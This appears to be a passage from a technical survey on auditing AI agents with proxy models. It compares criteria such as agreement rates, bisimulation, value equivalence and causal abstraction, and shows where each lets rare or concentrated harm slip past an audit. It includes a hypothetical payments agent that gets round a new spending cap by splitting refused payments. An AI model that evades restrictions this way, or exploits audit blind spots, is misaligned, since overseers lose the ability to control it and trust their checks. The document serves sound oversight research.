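*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) extends this to broader classes of functions. Suppose the two policies, each measured on its own runs, differ by at most ε in the per-step average of every function in a class that contains the true harm. Their total harm over *T* steps then differs by at most an amount proportional to *T*ε. If the auditor has only the agent's logs and compares what the two policies would do in those states, the bound weakens to one proportional to *T*²ε, the same quadratic growth as for action agreement.

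### Absolute and relative tolerance

In the payments example, value equivalence for harm ranks the proxies correctly:

| | Agent | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted harm | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Absolute error | | 0.001 | 0 |
| Relative error | | 100% | 0% |

Nobody can confirm exact equality from samples, so the auditor needs a tolerance. Conroy and colleagues use a fixed additive tolerance, treating two models as equivalent if their values differ by at most ε. Proxy A easily passes with ε = 0.01, even though it misses all of the agent's harm. This tolerance looks strict because total discounted harm can reach 100 here.

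The *relative error* is the difference in expected harm divided by the agent's expected harm. If it is at most ρ, with ρ below 1, then

agent's expected harm ≤ proxy's expected harm / (1 − ρ)

A proxy that does no harm can meet this condition only if the agent also does no harm, so any relative tolerance below 100% excludes Proxy A.

An additive tolerance ε is safe if the auditor adds it to the proxy's harm before comparing the total with the limit, as with the bound from the agreement rate. The danger is that the auditor chooses ε for convenience and then concludes that the agent is harmless because the proxy is.

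A relative tolerance takes more data to check, because the auditor has to measure the agent's own harm. Estimating that harm with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 harmful payments, or 100,000 episodes of 100 requests. A common minor harm can also hide a rare serious one. If the agent's filing errors add 0.1 to its expected harm and Proxy A reproduces them, the proxy's relative error on the total is only about 1%. The auditor should therefore apply the tolerance to each kind of harm separately.

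Experiments with both kinds of tolerance show that the right level depends heavily on the case. Pynadath and Marsella set the tolerance as a percentage of expected utility. When they allowed a 10% loss, 7 of the 66 types of bully needed only one model of the teacher, while another type still needed four models at 25%. Conroy and colleagues used additive tolerances in the strategy game StarCraft. A tolerance of 0.3 sometimes merged so many kinds of opponent that the player could no longer predict them accurately, and the quality of its strategies became erratic.

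### A proxy matched on the task reward

A developer may already have a proxy that predicts how well the agent does its job. Suppose, as before, that the payments agent earns a reward for each completed request, here 1. If an escalated request counts as completed, Proxy A is exactly value equivalent to the agent for this reward. If it doesn't count, the agent's expected discounted reward is 100 and Proxy A's is 99.999. The relative error is 0.001%, so Proxy A would pass even a strict relative tolerance on reward.

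The main advantage of proper value equivalence is that a model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the reward. So if the reward leaves out a harm, the model can be wrong about that harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a small class of models can be sufficient for the chosen policies and functions but unable to generate realistic environment behaviour. An auditor who receives a proxy from a developer therefore needs to know which quantities the developer fitted it to.

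### A harm that nobody listed

Matching the listed harms guarantees little about the others, as with the labels of a bisimulation metric. Abbeel and Ng show that performance degrades gradually when the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features. For harm, if the part that the features miss is between 0 and *u* at every step, it adds at most *u*/(1 − γ) to the difference between agent and proxy, or 100*u* at γ = 0.99. This bound is useful if a fraud score is slightly off. But if the list omits leaks of customer data and a leak scores 1, the bound is 100, the largest possible total.

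If an auditor uses a separate harm function for every combination of state and action, scoring 1 for that combination and 0 elsewhere, then matching the agent's values again requires strict imitation, as it does with an overly broad label. The proxy must act exactly as the agent does in every state the agent reaches, because dividing the discounted frequency of an action in a state by the discounted frequency of the state gives the probability that the agent takes that action there.

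Perhaps a few well-chosen quantities would determine most of the rest. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of recovering an environment's transition rule from the values an agent has learned. When transitions are random, almost any set of reward functions is enough if it has at least as many functions as there are states. A single reward function can fail, even if its values are known for all policies and all discount factors. The paper constructs environments where this happens for any number of states from four upwards.

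Their experiments were more encouraging than the theory. They trained a network to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions, then extracted the model of the arm's motion implicit in the network's values. The values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Planning with the extracted model gave nearly optimal results for a target velocity, although none of the training goals involved velocity.

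This is weak evidence in an audit. An arm's position depends on its earlier velocity, so a network that predicts positions well has to take velocity into account. But an agent may leak customer data without affecting its payments, in which case matching the payments reveals nothing about the leaks.

### Harm that is concentrated in a few episodes

Expected values also do not show how harm is distributed across episodes. Suppose another agent makes 100 fraudulent payments in one episode out of 100,000 and none in the rest, while its proxy makes one such payment in one episode out of 1,000. Both average 0.001 fraudulent payments per episode, but only the agent could empty an account in a single episode.

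Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that proper value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only for goals that depend on expected value alone. In their example, an environment offers a safe action and a gamble whose total reward is spread evenly between −2 and 2. A model in which both always yield 0 matches every expected value, so a cautious planner that relies on it has no reason to avoid the gamble. Matching the whole distribution of total reward solves this problem for any measure of risk but is intractable in general, so they also propose matching a chosen set of statistics.

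An auditor can do something similar within value equivalence. A state includes the whole history, so a harm function can score 1 at the end of any episode with at least ten fraudulent payments, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, its expected value is the probability of such an episode, which is 0.00001 for the agent with the concentrated harm and 0 for its proxy, which never makes more than one fraudulent payment per episode. But the auditor has to think to add this function to the list.

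### A new restriction on the agent

Suppose the company's system has never refused a payment, so Proxy B has matched the agent's expected harm in every state that occurred. The company then introduces a spending cap that blocks every harmful payment as first submitted. When a payment is refused, the agent splits it into two smaller ones that pass, while Proxy B escalates the request to a human. The agent therefore does as much harm as before, while Proxy B does none. An auditor who tests the cap only on Proxy B will wrongly conclude that it stops the agent's harm.

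Proxy B fails here because the cap was not among the conditions on which the auditor matched the two policies. Research on MuZero provides some evidence of how badly learned models do outside such conditions. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, plans with a model trained to predict only rewards, values and its own choice of moves. Grimm and colleagues showed that a simplified version of MuZero's training objective is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the resulting models are value equivalent, using 30 copies trained on each of Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two simple control problems, and 20 trained on the Atari game Breakout.

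The models were accurate only over short horizons, even for the policy that had produced the training data, and their errors grew steadily up to the 5 or 10 steps tested. Across all possible sequences of four actions (eight in Cart Pole), the gap between predicted and real rewards was larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same program learned later, except in Breakout, where the five-step horizon may have been too short to show a difference.

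These results show that training a model for value equivalence does not guarantee it, and that errors grow as behaviour moves away from the training data. A restriction that blocks something the agent often does is likely to move its behaviour away from that data. The models were of deterministic environments, though, so the results don't directly measure how a proxy for an agent would fail.

MuZero partly avoids the problem by concentrating its search on moves it would normally consider, where its model is more accurate. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. An auditor can take a similar precaution by relying on the proxy only under conditions close to those in which the auditor has compared it with the agent. For a restriction outside those conditions, the auditor should run the agent itself under the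 restriction and add the results to the comparison. If that isn't possible, the auditor has to predict what the agent will do when the system refuses a payment, which depends on why the agent was making the payment.

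## Whether the proxy must share the agent's reasons

Proxy B and the agent made the same harmful payments until the spending cap made them behave differently, so their reasons must have differed even while their payments matched. An agent's *reasons* here are the inputs its choices depend on and the internal steps that turn those inputs into actions. The term does not imply conscious thought.

The argument that a proxy must share the agent's reasons has three premises:

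1. An audit decision covers situations that nobody has observed yet.
2. What the agent does in those situations depends on what drives its choices.
3. A proxy can agree with the agent in every observed situation while different inputs drive it.

Therefore agreement in the observed situations does not show that the two will agree in the situations the decision covers.

Premise 1 holds for nearly every audit, but it matters much less when future requests come from the same mix as past ones, since a random sample then represents both. Premise 2 is close to a definition, and only Premise 3 needs evidence.

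### Same choices, different drivers

Suppose every special request so far carried both the finance director's name and an urgent mark. The agent pays because of the mark, but Proxy B pays because of the name. An auditor cannot detect this difference from logs of past requests. If the company then hides senders' names from its software, Proxy B will stop making harmful payments but the agent will continue, so an auditor who tests the change on Proxy B will give a false clearance.

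Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) proved in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that more observational data doesn't help. Suppose two models fit everything anyone could observe but disagree on a share *D* of possible interventions (deliberate changes to the system). A method that only observes must give the same answers whichever model is true, so its error rates in the two cases add up to at least *D*. In the worse case, it is wrong on at least *D*/2 of the interventions.

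They also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits whose ink colour tracked the size of the digit. After 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, which was also how often colour-based labels differed from shape-based ones.

The ambiguity also occurs in models of language models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fitted three simple models to language models' choices. All three predicted held-out choices about equally well, but one often identified a different attribute from the other two as the driver of a choice.

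Auditors are usually looking for mistakes, so the most worrying result for them comes from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which examined *circuits*, small subsets of a network's parts that are supposed to explain how it does a task. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, one circuit gave the network's answer in 98.7% of the cases the network got right but only 9.3% of the cases it got wrong. Many processes can produce a correct answer, but reproducing a particular mistake usually takes the process that caused it. Giving errors half the weight when extracting the circuit raised agreement on wrong answers to 37.0%. Using more distinct errors raised it to 44.2% but lowered agreement on correct answers to 91.4%.

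### Testing what drives a choice

The simplest test is to change one input and hold the rest fixed. An auditor can delete the urgent mark from a copy of a special request and give the copy to both models. The agent will now escalate it, but Proxy B will still pay it.

An auditor with access to a network's internals can also intervene partway through its computation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory. It uses a simple model with a few readable variables, and an *alignment* that assigns each variable to a group of the network's units and translates their activity into the variable's value. The simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if intervening on its variables always has the same result as the matching intervention on the network. A purely behavioural comparison is the special case in which the simple model has only an input and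 an output.

Say the simple model of the payments agent has two variables, "marked urgent" and "passes the routine checks", and pays if either is true. An *interchange intervention* tests it as follows:

1. Choose a base request that is not urgent and fails the checks. Both the simple model and the agent escalate it.
2. Choose a source request that is urgent, and record the activity of the units that supposedly represent urgency while the agent reads it.
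3. Run the agent on the base request again, but overwrite those units with the recorded activity.
4. Make the same swap in the simple model. Its "marked urgent" variable becomes true, so it pays.

If the agent also pays, the result supports the simple model. If the agent still escalates, either those units don't represent urgency or urgency doesn't drive the payment. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the term *interchange intervention accuracy* for the share of such tests in which the outputs match. At 100%, the abstraction is exact, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that in practice, work on large models aims for an approximate match.

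A high score means little if the alignment can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, some alignment maps any neural network to any algorithm. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear alignments, which assumes that networks store information linearly. An auditor who reports a causal abstraction should therefore also report which alignments were allowed.

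### How well open models explain closed ones

These internal tests can't be run on a closed model, so researchers often study an open one and hope the explanation also holds for the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues, at Meta, measured how often it does. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

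For each question *x*, they computed a model's log-odds ℓ(*x*), the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in log-odds, Δℓ, which is the sentence's *attribution*, or causal effect on the answer. Both quantities require only the probabilities that some APIs provide. For open models, they also recorded the model's attention α to each sentence and the change Δ*z* in its last internal representation.

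Each fidelity score is an *r*², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. In the table, *S* is the surrogate, *T* is the target, and *v* is the direction in a model's representation that separates the two answers.

| Level | What the score compares | Formula | Median on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Answers | *r*²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T) | 0.718 |
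| Attribution | Effects of removing a sentence | *r*²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T) | 0.451 |
| Mechanism | Attention to each sentence | *r*²(α_S, α_T) | 0.904 |
| Mechanism | Size of the internal change | *r*²(‖Δ*z*_S‖, ‖Δ*z*_T‖) | 0.843 |
| Mechanism | Alignment of that change with *v* | *r*²(cos(Δ*z*_S, *v*_S), cos(Δ*z*_T, *v*_T)) | 0.201 |
| Cross-level | Surrogate's attention and target's attributions | *r*²(α_S, Δℓ_T) | 0.002 |

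The first two medians cover all eleven models, and the mechanism rows cover five open ones. Models that give the same answer often differ in which sentences support it. They attend to much the same sentences, but attention barely indicates which sentences affect the answer, so matching attention patterns are poor evidence that two models reason alike. The attribution test is more informative and doesn't need access to model internals.

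Chlenski and colleagues point out that the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 overstates the contrast. Log-odds fall into two clusters, one for questions whose answer is "true" and one for "false", so the log-odds of two models that usually answer correctly will correlate strongly even if the models' confidence varies independently within each cluster. Among questions whose answer is "true", the medians were 0.498 for prediction and 0.428 for attribution. For "false", they were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions both models answered correctly, attribution had the higher median in both clusters, at 0.559 against 0.214 for prediction on "true" and 0.508 against 0.197 on "false", although selecting those questions also narrows the range of log-odds.

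So the study doesn't establish that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons. Their agreement on reasons is still low in absolute terms. The highest attribution score that noise would allow, estimated by repeated sampling, was at least 0.913, about twice the median score. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered the median to 0.168.

A surrogate can do much better on some questions than on others. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified, 82% of the time, the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. On the other questions, its success rate was 47%. An auditor can measure the strength of that support using only the surrogate, and so could use it to decide which explanations to trust. Qwen's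 confidence in its answer did not help with that decision.

These numbers come from multiple-choice tasks and from models that weren't trained to imitate each other, so a distilled proxy might do better. They also exclude the GPT-5 and Claude models, because the necessary probabilities aren't available for them. An auditor of such a model could instead rerun it many times with a sentence removed and count how often its action changes.

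In the payments example, attribution tests miss the same difference between Proxy A and the agent that the agreement rate misses. Removing a sentence from an ordinary request changes the actions of both in the same way, unless the deletion happens to create a special request. Proxy A would therefore appear to share the agent's reasons, which it does for ordinary requests.

### Replacement models built from transcoders

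Someone with full access to a language model can build a proxy out of the model itself. Each layer of such a model contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token's information separately. The MLPs are hard to read because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *transcoder*, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied to circuit analysis, takes an MLP's input and predicts its output through a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the formulas

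*z* = *f*(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc) and *ŷ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

where *h* is the MLP's input, *z* lists the activity of the features, *f* is an activation function, and *ŷ* is the predicted output. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features, and people then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a *replacement model* by replacing every MLP in a model with *cross-layer* transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later layers. For a small 18-layer model, their largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, counting only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

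A *local* replacement model matches the original more closely on one prompt. It reuses the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original's run on that prompt, and it adds an error term *e* = *y* − *ŷ* to each prediction *ŷ*, where *y* is the real MLP's output. Since *ŷ* + *e* = *y*, the local model's output is identical to the original's. This match holds by construction, so even an untrained transcoder with error terms would match exactly. The stored terms are wrong for any other prompt.

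The informative test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the effects. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can go wrong on a network whose workings are fully known. The network computes the absolute value of each input number separately. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognises that point and outputs the answer, although the network has no such feature. Training the transcoder to also match how the network's output responds to small changes in its input removed the feature in this example. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful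 Circuits* reports another failure in a toy model that computes a logical formula in several steps. A cross-layer transcoder can produce the same behaviour in a single step, hiding the intermediate ones.

Results from 2026 also show that a replacement can reconstruct an MLP's output more accurately yet preserve the whole model's behaviour less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active of the original neurons and added a small trained correction. This reconstructed the MLP's output worse than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without mattering to behaviour. The features that did not correspond to single neurons also varied more between training runs, which makes them doubtful evidence about the original. *Counterexamples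 to Local Reconstruction Gain as a Proxy for Final Fidelity* (2026) reports two cases in which a more accurate local approximation to attention made the final output less faithful.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a more demanding check, which scores MLP replacements under three conditions: replacing a single MLP, replacing all of them while feeding each the original model's clean inputs, and replacing all of them while letting errors pass from layer to layer. A replacement that performs each MLP's computation exactly would score about the same under all three.

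Researchers still commonly vouch for replacement models by showing that their outputs match the original's. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuits of a certain type in a small model, and ruled out a poor replacement model as the explanation because the replacement had matched 98.7% of the original's top tokens. But two models can match this closely and still use different circuits. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to this kind of inference and describe a better procedure from earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and its replacement model suggests that it first activates a feature for Texas. To test this in the original model, researchers swapped that feature for a California one, and the model answered "Sacramento". Anyone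 who can build a replacement model has the access needed to run the same kind of test.

### Inferring what an agent expects

Auditors sometimes explain an agent's choices by its *world model*, the probabilities it assigns to the results of its actions. For example, an agent that keeps trying a payment route that fails may expect the route to work. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support for this kind of inference. It shows that an agent that does well enough on all goals up to a sufficient length must have an accurate world model, and that an algorithm can recover this model from the agent's behaviour.

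Few agents are that capable. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, studied what happens when an agent performs poorly on a limited set of goals. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in a goal, *p*\* the best achievable chance of reaching it, and suppose the agent's own chance is below (1 − γ)*p*\*. (Here γ is a shortfall, not a discount factor.) They proved that one can construct a world model under which the same behaviour looks nearly optimal, within a smaller shortfall δ, although the model is wrong about the probability of some transition by more than

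(γ − δ) · *p*\* / ((2 − δ)*n*)

With γ = 0.2, δ = 0.05, *p*\* = 1 and *n* = 10, the error exceeds 0.0077, which is small for many purposes but over 700 times the frequency of special requests in the payments example.

Such a model *rationalises* the agent by changing the facts so that poor choices look sensible. The agent may expect what the model predicts, or it may know the true probabilities and plan badly. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, but a warning that the route fails might correct an agent with false expectations and do nothing for one that plans badly. A proxy built on the wrong explanation could therefore mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a warning will work.

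Lu and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent choose between two goals about how many times an action will have a given result in *n* tries. The point at which the agent's preference switches reveals the probability it acts on. If the agent's shortfall on these goals is close to zero, the estimate is within about 1/(2*n*) of the true probability. The method requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions to certify. It is also hard to use for rare events, since estimating a probability to within 1 in 100,000 would take goals with about 50,000 tries.

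### When outcomes are enough

Many auditors are not concerned with an agent's reasons. If a bank's agent refuses loans unfairly, the applicants are harmed whatever its reasons. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which tests language models for unfair treatment of groups, takes this position explicitly. Its surrogate must approximate the audited model's input-output behavior well enough to pick informative queries, but need not resemble the model internally. Three surrogates of different designs led to similar accuracy, though with only three runs each.

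*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) gives stronger evidence. Using only queries, a language model wrote surrogates for 32 clinical models, and these accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the originals' outputs. For two neural networks, the researchers also loaded the weights into the tool, which raised the figure only from 94.7% to 95.1%. An auditor can give such a model any combination of inputs, and so can separate influences that always occur together in real patients. The auditor can then learn from the model's behaviour much of what they would want to learn from its reasons. An agent whose input is a long history of messages and tool results has far too many possible inputs for this approach.

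An auditor who relies on outcomes also has to choose the right outcomes to match. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a linear surrogate to copy a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data. The 8% of variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate missed included much of what made the network accurate.

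House prices show the opposite danger. The surrogate was about equally faithful to the network in the middle of the income range, where both had trained, and in the richest tenth of districts. But the surrogate's typical error rose only from 0.72 in the middle range to 0.84 in the richest districts, while the network's rose from 0.52 to 0.93. An auditor who watched only the surrogate would have badly underestimated how much the network deteriorated.

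The proxy does not need to share the agent's reasons if the auditor has matched the two models on the quantity the decision is based on, and the agent will keep working in the same conditions. The same is true if the proxy only helps the auditor choose tests to run on the agent itself. Shared reasons matter when the decision depends on how the agent will respond to a change, such as a new restriction, a different mix of requests or a proposed fix.

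Even then, the auditor doesn't need to find the single correct explanation. Khanzadeh and colleagues' method starts with a list of candidate explanations, tests the real system with an intervention for which they predict different results, and discards those that were wrong. It repeats this until the remaining explanations predict the same result for every intervention within a chosen range, even if they describe different mechanisms. In the digit experiments, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

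The guarantee holds only if the true explanation is on the original list. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate explanation relied on, the method could issue certificates that were wrong about interventions on that unit, with no warning. Twenty more random interventions exposed the error in 69% of these certificates, so an auditor should reserve some queries for interventions not derived from any candidate.

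## Which criterion implies which

If an auditor shows that a proxy is close to an agent by one criterion, they can sometimes conclude that it is close by another without further tests. Several criteria measure the largest gap between agent and proxy over some family of questions. Total variation covers every yes-or-no question about a run, a bisimulation metric covers every property that a certain logic can express, and value equivalence covers only the expected values on the auditor's list.

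A criterion with a larger family of questions implies one with a smaller family, apart from changes of scale. But a family can be too small to be useful. Xu and colleagues point out that if the family contains only constant functions, the distance is always zero, however much the two policies differ in value.

### Bounds between the criteria

The table covers episodes of *T* steps with harm between 0 and 1 at each step, no discounting and a deterministic agent. Each row assumes that the measure on the left is at most δ and gives the largest value each of the other measures can then have. "No limit" means that the measure on the left can be zero while the other measure is at or near its maximum.

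| At most δ | Disagreement per step | Total variation | Bisimulation distance, harm only | Difference in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement per step, in the agent's states | – | *T*δ | *T*²δ | *T*²δ |
| Total variation over episodes | δ | – | *T*δ | *T*δ |
| Bisimulation distance, harm only, from the start | No limit | No limit | – | δ |
| Difference in expected harm | No limit | No limit | No limit | – |

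**Total variation bounds every other measure in the table.** A deterministic agent never produces a run containing an action it would not take, so if total variation is δ, the proxy produces such runs with probability at most δ. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this probability is the same if we instead follow the agent's runs and check whether the proxy would act differently. The proxy therefore disagrees with the agent at any given step of the agent's runs with probability at most δ. If both use the same random draws, their runs diverge with probability at most δ, and after that their harm differs by at most 1 per step, so the bound in the last two columns is *T*δ.

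The whole-episode rate is the same in the agent's states and the proxy's, whereas a per-step rate can be low in the agent's states and high in the proxy's. This symmetry helps an auditor who has only the agent's logs.

If the agent randomizes its actions, the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the agent's states, is at most 2δ. Randomness also weakens some bounds on harm. For a deterministic agent, Foster and colleagues bound the difference in total reward by a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. For a randomized agent, the main term of the bound is proportional to the distance itself, so halving the distance only halves that term instead of dividing it by four.

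**High agreement per step does not keep total variation small.** If the chance of disagreement at each step is δ, the chance of at least one disagreement in *T* steps can be as high as *T*δ. If a proxy disagrees with the agent independently on 0.1% of steps, total variation is 63% over 1,000 steps and more than 99.99% over 10,000. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer, 2014) describes a two-state chain in which any possible run can start from either state. The total variation between runs from the two states is still 1, because events occur at different frequencies that eventually reveal where a run began. Total variation is therefore of little use for an agent that runs indefinitely, unless the auditor fixes the run length.

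In Xu and colleagues' one-decision environment, the agent enters a permanent bad state with probability 10% and the proxy with probability 15%. Suppose the bad state causes 1 unit of harm per step and γ = 0.99. The two policies' action probabilities differ by 0.05 at the first step and are identical afterwards, so their discounted average difference is only 0.0005. But the distributions of states they visit differ by about 0.05 throughout, and the expected discounted harm is 9.9 for the agent and 14.85 for the proxy.

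**A zero bisimulation distance for harm implies equal expected harm, but the converse is false.** Suppose the agent does harm of 1 at every step in the first half of each episode and none in the second half, while the proxy does the reverse. Their expected harm is equal, but their harm differs by 1 at every step, so their bisimulation distance is *T*, the largest possible. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, call such guarantees asymmetrical because similar states must have similar values, but dissimilar states may also have similar values.

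Changing the metric can invalidate even the implication that otherwise holds. Castro and colleagues discuss a distance that, like Recursive Semantic Divergence, pairs two states' futures at random. This distance is always at least as large as the difference in value between the states. Subtracting the average of the two states' distances from themselves can make it smaller than that difference, and Castro and colleagues prove a bound for the corrected distance only with an extra term added.

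**Equal expected harm doesn't imply agreement on single actions.** If the agent pays one rare type of harmful request and the proxy pays a different, equally rare type, the two do the same expected harm but act differently on every request of either type. A bisimulation distance of zero for harm doesn't imply agreement either. The distance could be zero even if the proxy filed every ordinary payment under a different valid account code and so disagreed with the agent on 99.999% of requests.

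### Bisimulation with everything as a label

If the labels record everything an observer can see, bisimulation becomes stricter than total variation. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) describes the undiscounted distance as the smallest probability that two chains ever show different labels, over all ways of running them together one step at a time. Total variation is the smallest such probability over all ways of running them together, including those that use information about later steps, so it cannot exceed the bisimilarity distance.

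Total variation distance can be smaller than bisimulation distance when the proxy has its own memory. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the second step to decide whether to make a harmful payment, while the proxy tosses its coin at the first step and remembers the result. Their runs have the same distribution, so the total variation distance is zero. But after the first step the proxy's next action is certain and the agent's is not, so their bisimulation distance is ½.

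The bisimulation distance is stricter than total variation but easier to compute. Chen and Kiefer proved that deciding whether the total variation between two finite chains exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. The bisimulation distance can be computed in polynomial time, and an auditor with two finite chains can use it as an upper limit on their total variation.

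Without discounting, however, small errors in the transition probabilities can change the distance completely. Suppose the payments agent runs forever and harm is the only label. The agent is certain to make a harmful payment eventually and Proxy A never makes one, so their distance is 1. The distance would still be 1 if only one request in a trillion were special, but 0 if none were. Fatmi and colleagues give an example in which two states are 0.05 apart and an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities raises the distance to 1. They also give a polynomial-time test for whether a given distance can jump like this. An auditor who estimated the probabilities from logs should run that test before relying on a small undiscounted distance.

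### Outcomes and reasons

None of the outcome criteria implies that the proxy and the agent act for the same reasons. The proxy matched the agent even though the proxy paid because of the finance director's name and the agent paid because of the urgent mark.

Whether shared reasons imply the same outputs depends on how strictly the auditor tests for shared reasons. An exact causal abstraction must also hold when nobody intervenes, so it implies the same outputs on every input it covers. Attribution scores are a weaker test because they compare only changes in log-odds. If a proxy's log-odds of paying are always 3 lower than the agent's, removing a sentence changes both by the same amount and the attribution score is perfect, but the proxy will escalate some requests that the agent pays.

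The measurements by Chlenski and colleagues also show no fixed order between the prediction and attribution scores. Across seven evaluation settings, the prediction score was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons between models, but not in the other 25.

### What is compared, and over which states

Every criterion involves two separate choices. The first is what to compare, which can be actions, whole trajectories, consequences, chosen values or reasons. The second is which states to compare them in, and whether to take the average or the worst case. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) includes the choice of states in its definition of fidelity, which is the average squared difference between a proxy's predicted probabilities and the target's under a stated distribution of inputs. That distribution can differ from the one used to fit the proxy.

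A limit on the worst-case error also limits the average error under any distribution. But an average error of δ allows an error as large as δ/*p* in a state with probability *p*. The average can also rise under a new distribution, but to no more than *K*δ if no state becomes more than *K* times as likely. For example, if special requests became 100 times as common, Proxy A's disagreement rate would rise from 0.001% to 0.1%.

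Total variation takes the worst case over questions about a run, but it weights runs by their probability, so a tiny value is compatible with any behaviour in a sufficiently rare state.

The table shows the results for the payments example. The last two rows use variants of the example, one in which the company introduces a spending cap and one in which the agent pays because of the urgent mark.

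| What is compared | Over which states | Proxy A | Proxy B | Closer to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions (agreement) | All requests, on average | 99.999% | 95% | A |
| Single actions (agreement) | Special requests only | 0% | 100% | B |
| Trajectories (total variation) | Episodes of 100 requests | 0.001 | 0.994 | A |
| Consequences (bisimulation, all labels) | All requests, on average | 0.001 | 5 | A |
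| Consequences (bisimulation, harm only) | All requests, on average | 0.001 | 0 | B |
| Consequences (bisimulation, harm only) | Worst case | 1.001 | 0 | B |
| Expected harm (relative error) | All requests, on average | 100% | 0% | B |
| Expected harm under the spending cap (relative error) | All requests, on average | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Reasons (effect of deleting the urgent mark) | Special requests only | No effect; the agent stops paying | No effect; the agent stops paying | Neither |

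The ranking reverses because the difference in harm equals the number of times the proxy and agent differ multiplied by the harm at stake each time. Proxy A differs from the agent 0.001 times per episode, with a harm of 1 at stake each time. Proxy B differs 5 times per episode, with no harm at stake. A ranks higher under agreement and total variation, which depend only on how often the proxy and agent differ. Harm-based bisimulation and value equivalence depend on the product, so B ranks higher under those.

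Changing either the requests examined or the labels used reverses the ranking of A and B. Agreement favours B when the auditor looks only at special requests, and bisimulation favours A when the labels include everything. An auditor who reports "a bisimulation distance of 0.001" or "99.999% agreement" without stating both the requests and the labels therefore says little about harm.

### What each audit decision needs

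To refuse agents whose expected harm is above a threshold, an auditor needs a limit ε on how much the agent's expected harm can differ from the proxy's in the conditions where the agent will work. The auditor can allow the agent if the proxy's expected harm plus ε is within the threshold, and refuse it if the proxy's expected harm minus ε is above the threshold. If neither holds, the auditor must find a better proxy or test the agent itself. To avoid false clearances, the auditor needs only a guarantee that the agent's expected harm exceeds the proxy's by at most ε, because a proxy that exaggerates harm can cause only false alarms.

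An auditor who tolerates no harm cannot use any ε above zero, but does not need a distance. It is enough that the proxy can do harm if the agent ever can. Proxy B meets this condition, unlike Proxy A.

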